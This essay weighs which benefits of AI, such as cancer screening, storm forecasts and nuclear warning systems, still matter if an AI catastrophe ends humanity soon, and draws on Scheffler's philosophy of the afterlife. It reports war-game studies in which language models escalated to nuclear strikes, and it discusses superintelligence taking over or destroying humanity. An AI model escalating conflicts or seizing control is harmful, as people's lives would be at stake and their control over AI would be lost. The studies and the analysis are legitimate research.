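AI can also help doctors find diseases they already know how to treat. In the MASAI trial, more than 100,000 Swedish women had mammograms to screen for breast cancer (Hernström et al., 2025). Radiologists who worked with an AI system found 29 percent more cancers than those who followed the usual procedure, and had 44 percent fewer readings to do. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, so the number of lives saved will be smaller than these figures suggest, but a hospital can install such a system in months.

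### How likely nuclear war is

There have been too few nuclear wars to estimate the chance of another from past frequency, so researchers mostly rely on expert judgement. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said about 5 percent and the median superforecaster about 1 percent. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year.

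Estimates are higher if they include smaller wars. Luisa Rodriguez (2019) combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate a risk of about 1.1 percent a year for nuclear war of any size. The earlier example assumed that AI removed a 1 percent yearly risk of a war that would kill a billion people, which is much more favourable to AI than these estimates justify.

Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.24 percent, as the experts estimate, a war would kill a billion people, and AI removes a quarter of the risk. AI would then prevent an average of 600,000 deaths a year, about half as many as tuberculosis causes. With the superforecasters' lower estimate of the risk, it would prevent about 120,000 a year. Even on the experts' estimate, the chance of such a war in the next five years is about 1.2 percent, so there would almost certainly be no war for AI to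 prevent in that time.

### How AI could make nuclear war less likely, or more likely

AI might improve nuclear warning systems by comparing data from satellites, radar and other sensors to catch errors sooner. In 1979, American officers saw signs of a huge Soviet attack on their screens because somebody had loaded a training program onto a computer. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

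Fewer false alarms might not mean less danger, because leaders might take each alarm more seriously. Suppose a country has one false alarm every ten years and a 1 percent chance of launching its missiles in response to each. Its risk of starting a war by mistake is 0.1 percent a year. If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, but leaders trust the system enough to launch in response to one alarm in five, the risk doubles to 0.2 percent a year.

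Trusting the system would be especially risky because real attacks are so rare. If a real attack happened once in a thousand years and a false alarm once in a hundred, ten out of eleven alarms would be false. Engineers also have no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so they must train and test an AI system on simulations.

AI could change how long leaders have to decide how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. AI that analysed the evidence of an attack in seconds could give a president more of that time to think. But if each country expected its rival to act faster with AI, both might speed up their procedures or let machines make some decisions.

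AI could also help countries check whether their rivals are keeping arms control agreements. In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute found more than 100 new missile silos in western China by examining commercial satellite images. AI could search such images of the whole world every day, which would make cheating harder.

The same ability could be dangerous. Countries hide some of their missiles on trucks and submarines so that they can strike back if attacked, which discourages others from attacking. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn of the research organisation RAND warned that AI might make these weapons easier to find. A country that feared losing them might build more, or use them early in a crisis. Geist and Lohn add that what rivals believe about AI may matter as much as what it can do, so even a tracking system that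 did not work could cause an arms race.

The race to build AI could lead to war. If a country believed that a rival was about to build superintelligence and become unbeatable, it might attack while it still could. Bostrom lists higher geopolitical stakes as one way that near-AGI systems might trigger a major war. He also hopes that superintelligence would help governments avoid war, but nobody can count on that help from a superintelligence that is going to destroy humanity.

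### Language models in simulated crises

A country that wanted advice from AI in a crisis would probably use a language model, an AI that learns from text and answers in words. Researchers have begun to test how these models behave in war games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations where copies of the same model controlled eight imaginary countries. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The simulations began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some degree, often by building up arms, and a few games included nuclear strikes. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that its developer had not trained to follow instructions safely.

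Later models were more sophisticated but no more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and designed for battlefield use. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, although the rules allowed it. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, so a model that seems cautious in one test may not be in a real crisis.

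Such results are hard to interpret without knowing how people would have played. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on strategy but differed over particular actions, and the models were sometimes more aggressive. The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so they were poor at simulating how different people would act.

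These studies are better evidence against letting language models make military decisions than against asking them for advice. In the games that Rivera and Payne ran, the models decided alone and no real lives were at stake. A human leader might ignore reckless advice, or use good advice to spot an opponent's peaceful intentions. The models tested are also older than today's best, which might do better. To show that AI advice makes war less likely, researchers would need to compare leaders who have it with leaders who do not, which these studies did not do.

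Someone who wants benefits from AI before a catastrophe has a weaker reason to use it to prevent nuclear war than to prevent disease, because its effect on the risk of war is harder to measure. A hospital can measure whether a screening system finds more cancers, but a government cannot observe the wars that its warning system prevented, and might not know whether the system raised or lowered the risk.

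### Which benefits need superintelligence

Many of the benefits AI can deliver soon don't require superintelligence, because they come from specialised systems that do one kind of task. The AI in the Swedish trial reads breast X-rays, and Insilico's software looks for drugs.

Hurricane forecasting is another example. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, which gives people an extra day to prepare or leave. The World Meteorological Organization has estimated that tropical storms killed an average of 43 people a day over 50 years, so even perfect forecasts would reduce the world's death rate far less than better medicine would. But the model is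 already in use, and a weather-forecasting system has no obvious way to take over the world.

Specialised systems are not always safe. A model that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a dangerous virus, and software that finds missile launchers for inspectors can also find them for an attacker. These dangers differ from the loss of control that people fear from superintelligence, but they could cause the disasters that AI was supposed to prevent. The risk therefore depends more on what a system can do than on whether it is specialised.

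General models might speed up medicine in ways that specialised ones can't, because they can read the whole scientific literature, plan experiments and write the documents regulators require. Primack and Rychlewski report that opponents of an AI slowdown use this argument, warning that delaying the most advanced models would also delay life-saving medicines. Primack and Rychlewski reply that "rhetoric" is no substitute for results. The drugs closest to approval offer little support for the warning. A halt with exemptions for medicine, such as MIRI's, could also keep the specialised tools that have produced most of the results so far.

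Bostrom hopes for cures for ageing and every disease, which would probably need superintelligence or something close to it. He thinks weaker AI might produce a treatment for ageing before superintelligence arrives, but considers this more plausible if superintelligence is decades away. Someone who expects catastrophe soon therefore cannot assume such a treatment will come before it.

If catastrophe is unavoidable, superintelligence could deliver these cures only if it left humanity alone for long enough first. If it killed everyone within weeks, it would save almost nobody before then. If people lost control gradually over ten or twenty years, new treatments might reach billions of them. Hoping for this means assuming that superintelligence will spend years helping people and eventually destroy humanity. That could happen if its goals changed later or if it needed people's cooperation for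 a while, but it is much more speculative than the benefits of a cancer test that already works.

The table below compares the main benefits. The delays are rough estimates, and "danger" includes an AI takeover and other disasters the same AI might cause.

| Benefit | Likely delay | Kind of AI needed | Does that AI add to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better storm forecasts | None; already in use | Specialised | Hardly |
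| Earlier detection of treatable diseases | Months to a few years | Specialised | Hardly |
| New uses for existing drugs | Under a year in an emergency, otherwise several years | Specialised, perhaps with help from general models | A little |
| Drugs now in late trials | 1 to 4 years | Specialised; the AI has already done most of its work | Hardly |
| New drugs that researchers start looking for today | About 6 to 10 years | Specialised or general | Somewhat, since similar tools could help design weapons |
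| Better nuclear warning and arms inspections | Several years | Specialised | Yes, if leaders trust it too much or use it to find hidden missiles |
| Advice to leaders in a crisis | Available now, but unproven | General | Possibly, by encouraging escalation |
| Cures for ageing and most diseases | Unknown, and probably years of trials after discovery | Probably superintelligence | Yes; it may cause the catastrophe |
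| Lasting help in avoiding war | Unknown | Probably superintelligence with goals compatible with human ones | Yes, if its goals turn out to be different |

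## What a rescue or a cure is worth when the end is near

A doctor who saves someone of average age usually gives that person about 40 more years of life. If an AI catastrophe will kill everyone in five years, the same rescue adds at most five years, about an eighth as many. Some treatments lose much less of their value than this and others lose all of it, depending on how soon the patient would have died without treatment.

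Suppose that, without the catastrophe, a patient would die after *a* years if untreated and after *b* years if treated. The treatment then adds *b* − *a* years. If the catastrophe comes after *T* years, the treatment adds only

min(*b*, *T*) − min(*a*, *T*),

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Here are the results for five invented patients if the catastrophe is five years away:

| Patient | Death if untreated | Death if treated | Usual gain | Gain before the catastrophe |
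|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small child with severe malaria | Within days | After 60 years | 60 years | 5 years |
| 40-year-old with sepsis | Within days | After 40 years | 40 years | 5 years |
| 80-year-old with pneumonia | Within days | After 8 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| 60-year-old with cancer | After 3 years | After 20 years | 17 years | 2 years |
| 50-year-old with high blood pressure | After 15 years | After 30 years | 15 years | None |

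People who would otherwise die soon gain the most. The child and the 80-year-old now gain the same five years, although old and young people would usually prefer different launch dates for superintelligence. A hospital with one dose of medicine might normally give it to the child because she has more years ahead of her, but that reason no longer applies.

The catastrophe also changes which treatments are good value. Patients take HIV drugs every year, so each extra year of life still costs about the same. A $4,000 operation that normally adds 40 years of life costs $100 per year gained, but $800 if the catastrophe comes after five. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving aims to fund health programmes that add a year of healthy life for $100 or less, so the operation would no longer qualify. But a funder who was sure of the catastrophe should accept higher prices, because any money left when it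 comes would help nobody.

### How charities allow for the end of the world

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, estimates that bed nets funded by one of its grants will prevent about 67,000 deaths from malaria. If each person saved lived another 60 years, the nets would add about 4 million life-years. If a catastrophe were five years away and the malaria deaths would have been spread evenly over the next two years, each person saved would gain an average of four years. The nets would then add about 268,000 life-years, one fifteenth as many.

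Charity evaluators usually discount later benefits rather than assume that the world will end on a particular date. In 2022 GiveWell's discount rate was 4 percent a year, of which 1.4 points allowed for the chance that a major event, such as a catastrophe or political upheaval, might prevent the benefits. In a forum post, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, OscarD (2022) argued that 1.4 points was too low for anyone who expected transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes the world. One forecast gave even odds of such AI by 2040, which works out at about a 3.8 percent chance a year.

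OscarD calculated that raising GiveWell's total discount rate to 7 percent would make deworming charities look about 45 percent less cost-effective. The estimate falls because the main expected benefit of deworming is that treated children earn more as adults. GiveWell applied its discount rate to future earnings but not to the deaths a programme prevented, so a higher rate would have lowered its estimate for bed nets much less.

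Someone who expects extinction should also count fewer added years for each life that bed nets save. With a 3.8 percent chance of extinction every year, a rescue that normally adds 40 years would add about 20 on average. But readers of OscarD's post pointed out that transformative AI might not kill anyone. If its arrival had only a one in ten chance of causing extinction, the yearly risk would be 0.38 percent and the rescue would still add about 37 years.

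GiveWell later commissioned *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* from Rethink Priorities. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) summarises three evaluations of that review. The evaluators generally supported GiveWell's view that a benefit isn't worth less merely because it comes later, but there was disagreement about how to discount health benefits. GiveWell's view is compatible with allowing for extinction. A year of life in 2050 can be worth as much as one today and still count for less in the calculation, because the patient may not live to see it.

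### If AI might still go well

The same readers argued that AI could make a saved life worth far more than usual. If superintelligence cured ageing, a patient who survived until then might live for centuries. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI kills everyone in five years and a 10 percent chance that it gives everyone Bostrom's 1,400 years. Saving someone today would then add an average of about 145 years, more than three times the usual 40. Even a 2.5 percent chance of the good outcome would keep the average at about 40.

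This makes it more important to keep people alive, but it is a poor reason to take risks with AI. Everyone else could also live for 1,400 years in the good outcome, so they would lose far more than before from anything that made the catastrophe more likely. If the catastrophe is unavoidable, the rescue is still worth at most five years.

The hope that AI goes well can also be a reason to help people sooner. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains why the grantmaker raised its commitment for the year from $175 million. The main reason was that it expects more money for the programmes GiveWell recommends in future. A secondary reason was that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for charity. A donor who expects catastrophe might also give now, because later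 gifts would buy fewer years of life.

### Scheffler's doomsday

Counting life-years assumes that a year just before the end of the world is as good as any other. In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) gives reasons to doubt this. He argues that much of what we care about depends on the "afterlife", by which he means other people living on after we die.

Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks that most people would feel deep dismay, even though they would not live to see it, and that many of their projects would seem less worth pursuing.

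Scheffler's main example is cancer research, which he says would suffer for two reasons. A cure may be so far off that the asteroid would strike first. And a cure is valuable mainly because it would help many people over a long period, but there would be no patients after the asteroid. Scheffler adds that even an immediate cure would help people only briefly, so scientists might lose much of their motivation to look for one.

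The second reason is more convincing for an old researcher than for a young one. A 30-year-old scientist who expects to live to 80 would know that the asteroid was fifty years away. A cure found in ten years could help patients for forty years, which is a long time. An AI catastrophe in five years would threaten the research much more, and would also kill the scientist.

Grief for friends and family might explain some of the dismay, because the asteroid would kill them too. Scheffler therefore adds a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early, but humanity will end when the youngest generation dies. Scheffler finds it plausible that such a world would be full of apathy and despair, and that even food, music and sex might give people less pleasure.

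Scheffler thinks the loss would be more than psychological. A drug that made people falsely believe humanity would survive might restore their enthusiasm for work, but he expects most of us would not regard this as equivalent to saving humanity. We seem to think the value of many projects depends on whether later generations will actually exist. He finds this plausible for cancer research but is less sure about intellectual work, which might remain just as valuable even if people lost interest in it.

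He also names exceptions. People in severe pain would still want it to stop, and friendships would probably still matter, perhaps even more. Much of medicine falls under these exceptions because it relieves pain or gives people more time with those they love.

### Wolf and other critics

The philosopher Susan Wolf doubts that people would have good reason to despair. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, she thinks news of humanity's end would be a shock, but people could and should eventually "snap out of it". They could still create beautiful things, gain wisdom and help each other. Scheffler and Wolf could both be right, because he is mainly predicting how people would react, while she is asking how they should.

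Scheffler and Wolf disagree about a boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will eventually break apart. Scheffler thinks the boy would have a point if the end were about eighty years away, but Wolf thinks he would still have enough time and reason to do something useful. If the end were five years away, homework that prepared him for a career would be hard to defend, but he would still have good reason to visit a sick grandmother.

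*How Climate Change Threatens Meaning in Life* (Blog of the APA, 2021) adapts Wolf's reply for people who love the outdoors and expect to lose the places they care about. They might come to value looking after each other in their grief, or spend more time outdoors while they can. Trisel (2004) argued years before Scheffler's lectures that people greatly exaggerate when they say life would be pointless without future generations.

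In Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston compares one version of Scheffler's idea to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. In that version, a life can have value only if people with valuable lives come after it. Since humanity will end eventually, the last generation's lives would have no value, so neither would their parents' lives, and so on back to the first humans.

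Johnston isn't sure that Scheffler accepts this strong claim, and someone could avoid the problem by holding that only some projects depend on later generations. But Johnston's argument shows that some things must be valuable even without a future. His examples include joy and helping people in distress now.

An essay in The Point defends Scheffler's view by pointing out that nobody would start looking for a cancer cure hours before dying. That is true, but a nurse might well spend those hours relieving a patient's pain. The cancer example shows only that long projects need time, not that nothing would be worth doing.

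### Relief now and projects for later

In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, the philosopher Travis Timmerman calls a project future-oriented if it mainly aims to benefit people who do not exist yet, and present-oriented if it aims to benefit people who already exist. The end of humanity would remove most of the reason for future-oriented projects, but Timmerman thinks present-oriented ones could keep their value.

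Timmerman gives the example of an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The sculpture was always going to melt by morning, and the same guests will still enjoy it just as much, so he sees no reason for her to think it less worthwhile. A doctor's work is often similar, since a patient with a broken leg needs it set whether or not anyone will be alive in a hundred years.

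Timmerman's most important example is global poverty. He argues that people could replace much of the meaning they lost from future-oriented projects by helping the poor. He also argues that a cancer researcher might even do more good this way, because other scientists would probably take over the research, whereas charities that save lives are short of money. This might not work if people learned of the end too late, or if society collapsed.

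Applying the distinction to cures that AI discovers goes beyond what Scheffler or Timmerman argues, since Scheffler's subject is not AI and Timmerman does not discuss such cures. When it is applied to them, the answer differs for different kinds of medical work.

Relieving pain and treating people with existing medicines are the clearest cases of immediate relief. If AI helps a hospital find cancers that surgeons can remove this month, the patients are already alive and get most of the benefit soon, though those who would have survived until the catastrophe without surgery gain no extra years. A drug that AI has already discovered and regulators have approved is similar, because it only has to be made and delivered. But research that will produce a cure only after the catastrophe has almost no value as medicine.

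A cure that AI discovers quickly lies between the two. Speed eases Scheffler's first worry, that success may be far off, although trials would still take years. It does less to ease the second, because even a cure that arrives in time will not help patients for long.

Suppose a new drug would normally prevent a million deaths a year for 50 years and give each patient 15 more years of life, adding 750 million life-years in total. If the drug becomes available in two years and the catastrophe comes in five, it can prevent only 3 million deaths, and those patients gain an average of a year and a half. The total is then 4.5 million life-years, or 0.6 percent of the usual amount.

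By comparison, a rescue today that would normally give someone 40 more years keeps 12.5 percent of its value. The new drug loses much more because it reaches fewer patients and gives each of them less time. To compensate, AI would have to make developing the drug about twenty times cheaper, which is unlikely while human trials remain expensive. Someone who is sure of a catastrophe in five years should therefore usually spend more on delivering existing treatments and less on looking for new ones, even if AI is very good at finding them.

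Timmerman's two categories are harder to apply here, because he counts a project as present-oriented if it will later help people who are already alive. A cure that arrives in two years would mostly help people alive today, so it is present-oriented in his sense even though it loses over 99 percent of its usual value. For an AI catastrophe with a known date, it is more useful to ask how much of a project's benefit will come before that date.

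### Whether people would keep working

An AI system could keep searching for molecules, but people would still have to make treatments, test them and give them to patients. Trials, for example, need nurses and volunteers. If Scheffler is right about despair, some of these people might stop taking part, and the benefits of AI would be smaller than calculated.

Scheffler bases his prediction partly on the novel *The Children of Men*, which may not support it. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that society in the novel breaks down partly because people hoard goods for their old age, when there will be nobody younger to look after them. In the film version, a child is born but the fighting continues. People who expected everyone to die in five years would have less reason to save for old age, though they might also see less reason to go to work.

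There is some evidence that people value life even when little of it remains. Most of the elderly hospital patients in a study Bostrom cites would give up very little of their remaining time, even for excellent health. These patients expected the world to go on without them, so the study can't show how people would feel if the world were about to end. But even if people despaired, saving their lives would still be worthwhile unless a year of despair were worse than no year at all, and Scheffler doesn't claim that it is.

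Philosophers also disagree about whether people could find satisfaction in work that nobody would remember. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler describes Harry Frankfurt's view that an artist could still enjoy making a great painting even if all its viewers would soon be dead. Altshuler replies that most artists work for an audience, and that someone can believe art is valuable without wanting to make any. This objection applies less to medicine than to painting, because a doctor can see that a patient is better without approval from future generations.

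### What remains of preventing a nuclear war

Preventing a nuclear war normally saves people now alive and may also protect the generations after them. *The Significance of Future Generations* (Altshuler, 2020) describes how the political thinker Hans Morgenthau emphasised the second benefit in 1961. Morgenthau thought people give their lives meaning partly by leaving something behind for others. A nuclear war would make that impossible by destroying both their works and the civilization that could remember them.

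If an AI catastrophe will end humanity soon anyway, preventing a nuclear war cannot protect later generations. It can still spare people from burns, radiation and hunger, and let them live through the years that remain.

Scheffler argues that, in some respects, the existence of future people matters more to us than our own survival, which might suggest that these years matter little once posterity is lost. Hiller answers with the example of a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples is no disaster while the oranges remain, but losing both is fatal. This doesn't show that oranges are more valuable than apples, since the traveller could equally have lost the oranges first.

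People in the infertility scenario also face both their own deaths and a future with no one to follow them, so their despair doesn't show which loss is worse. Hiller does not apply the example to an unavoidable catastrophe, but it suggests that losing future generations could make the people now alive matter more, giving us more reason to protect them.
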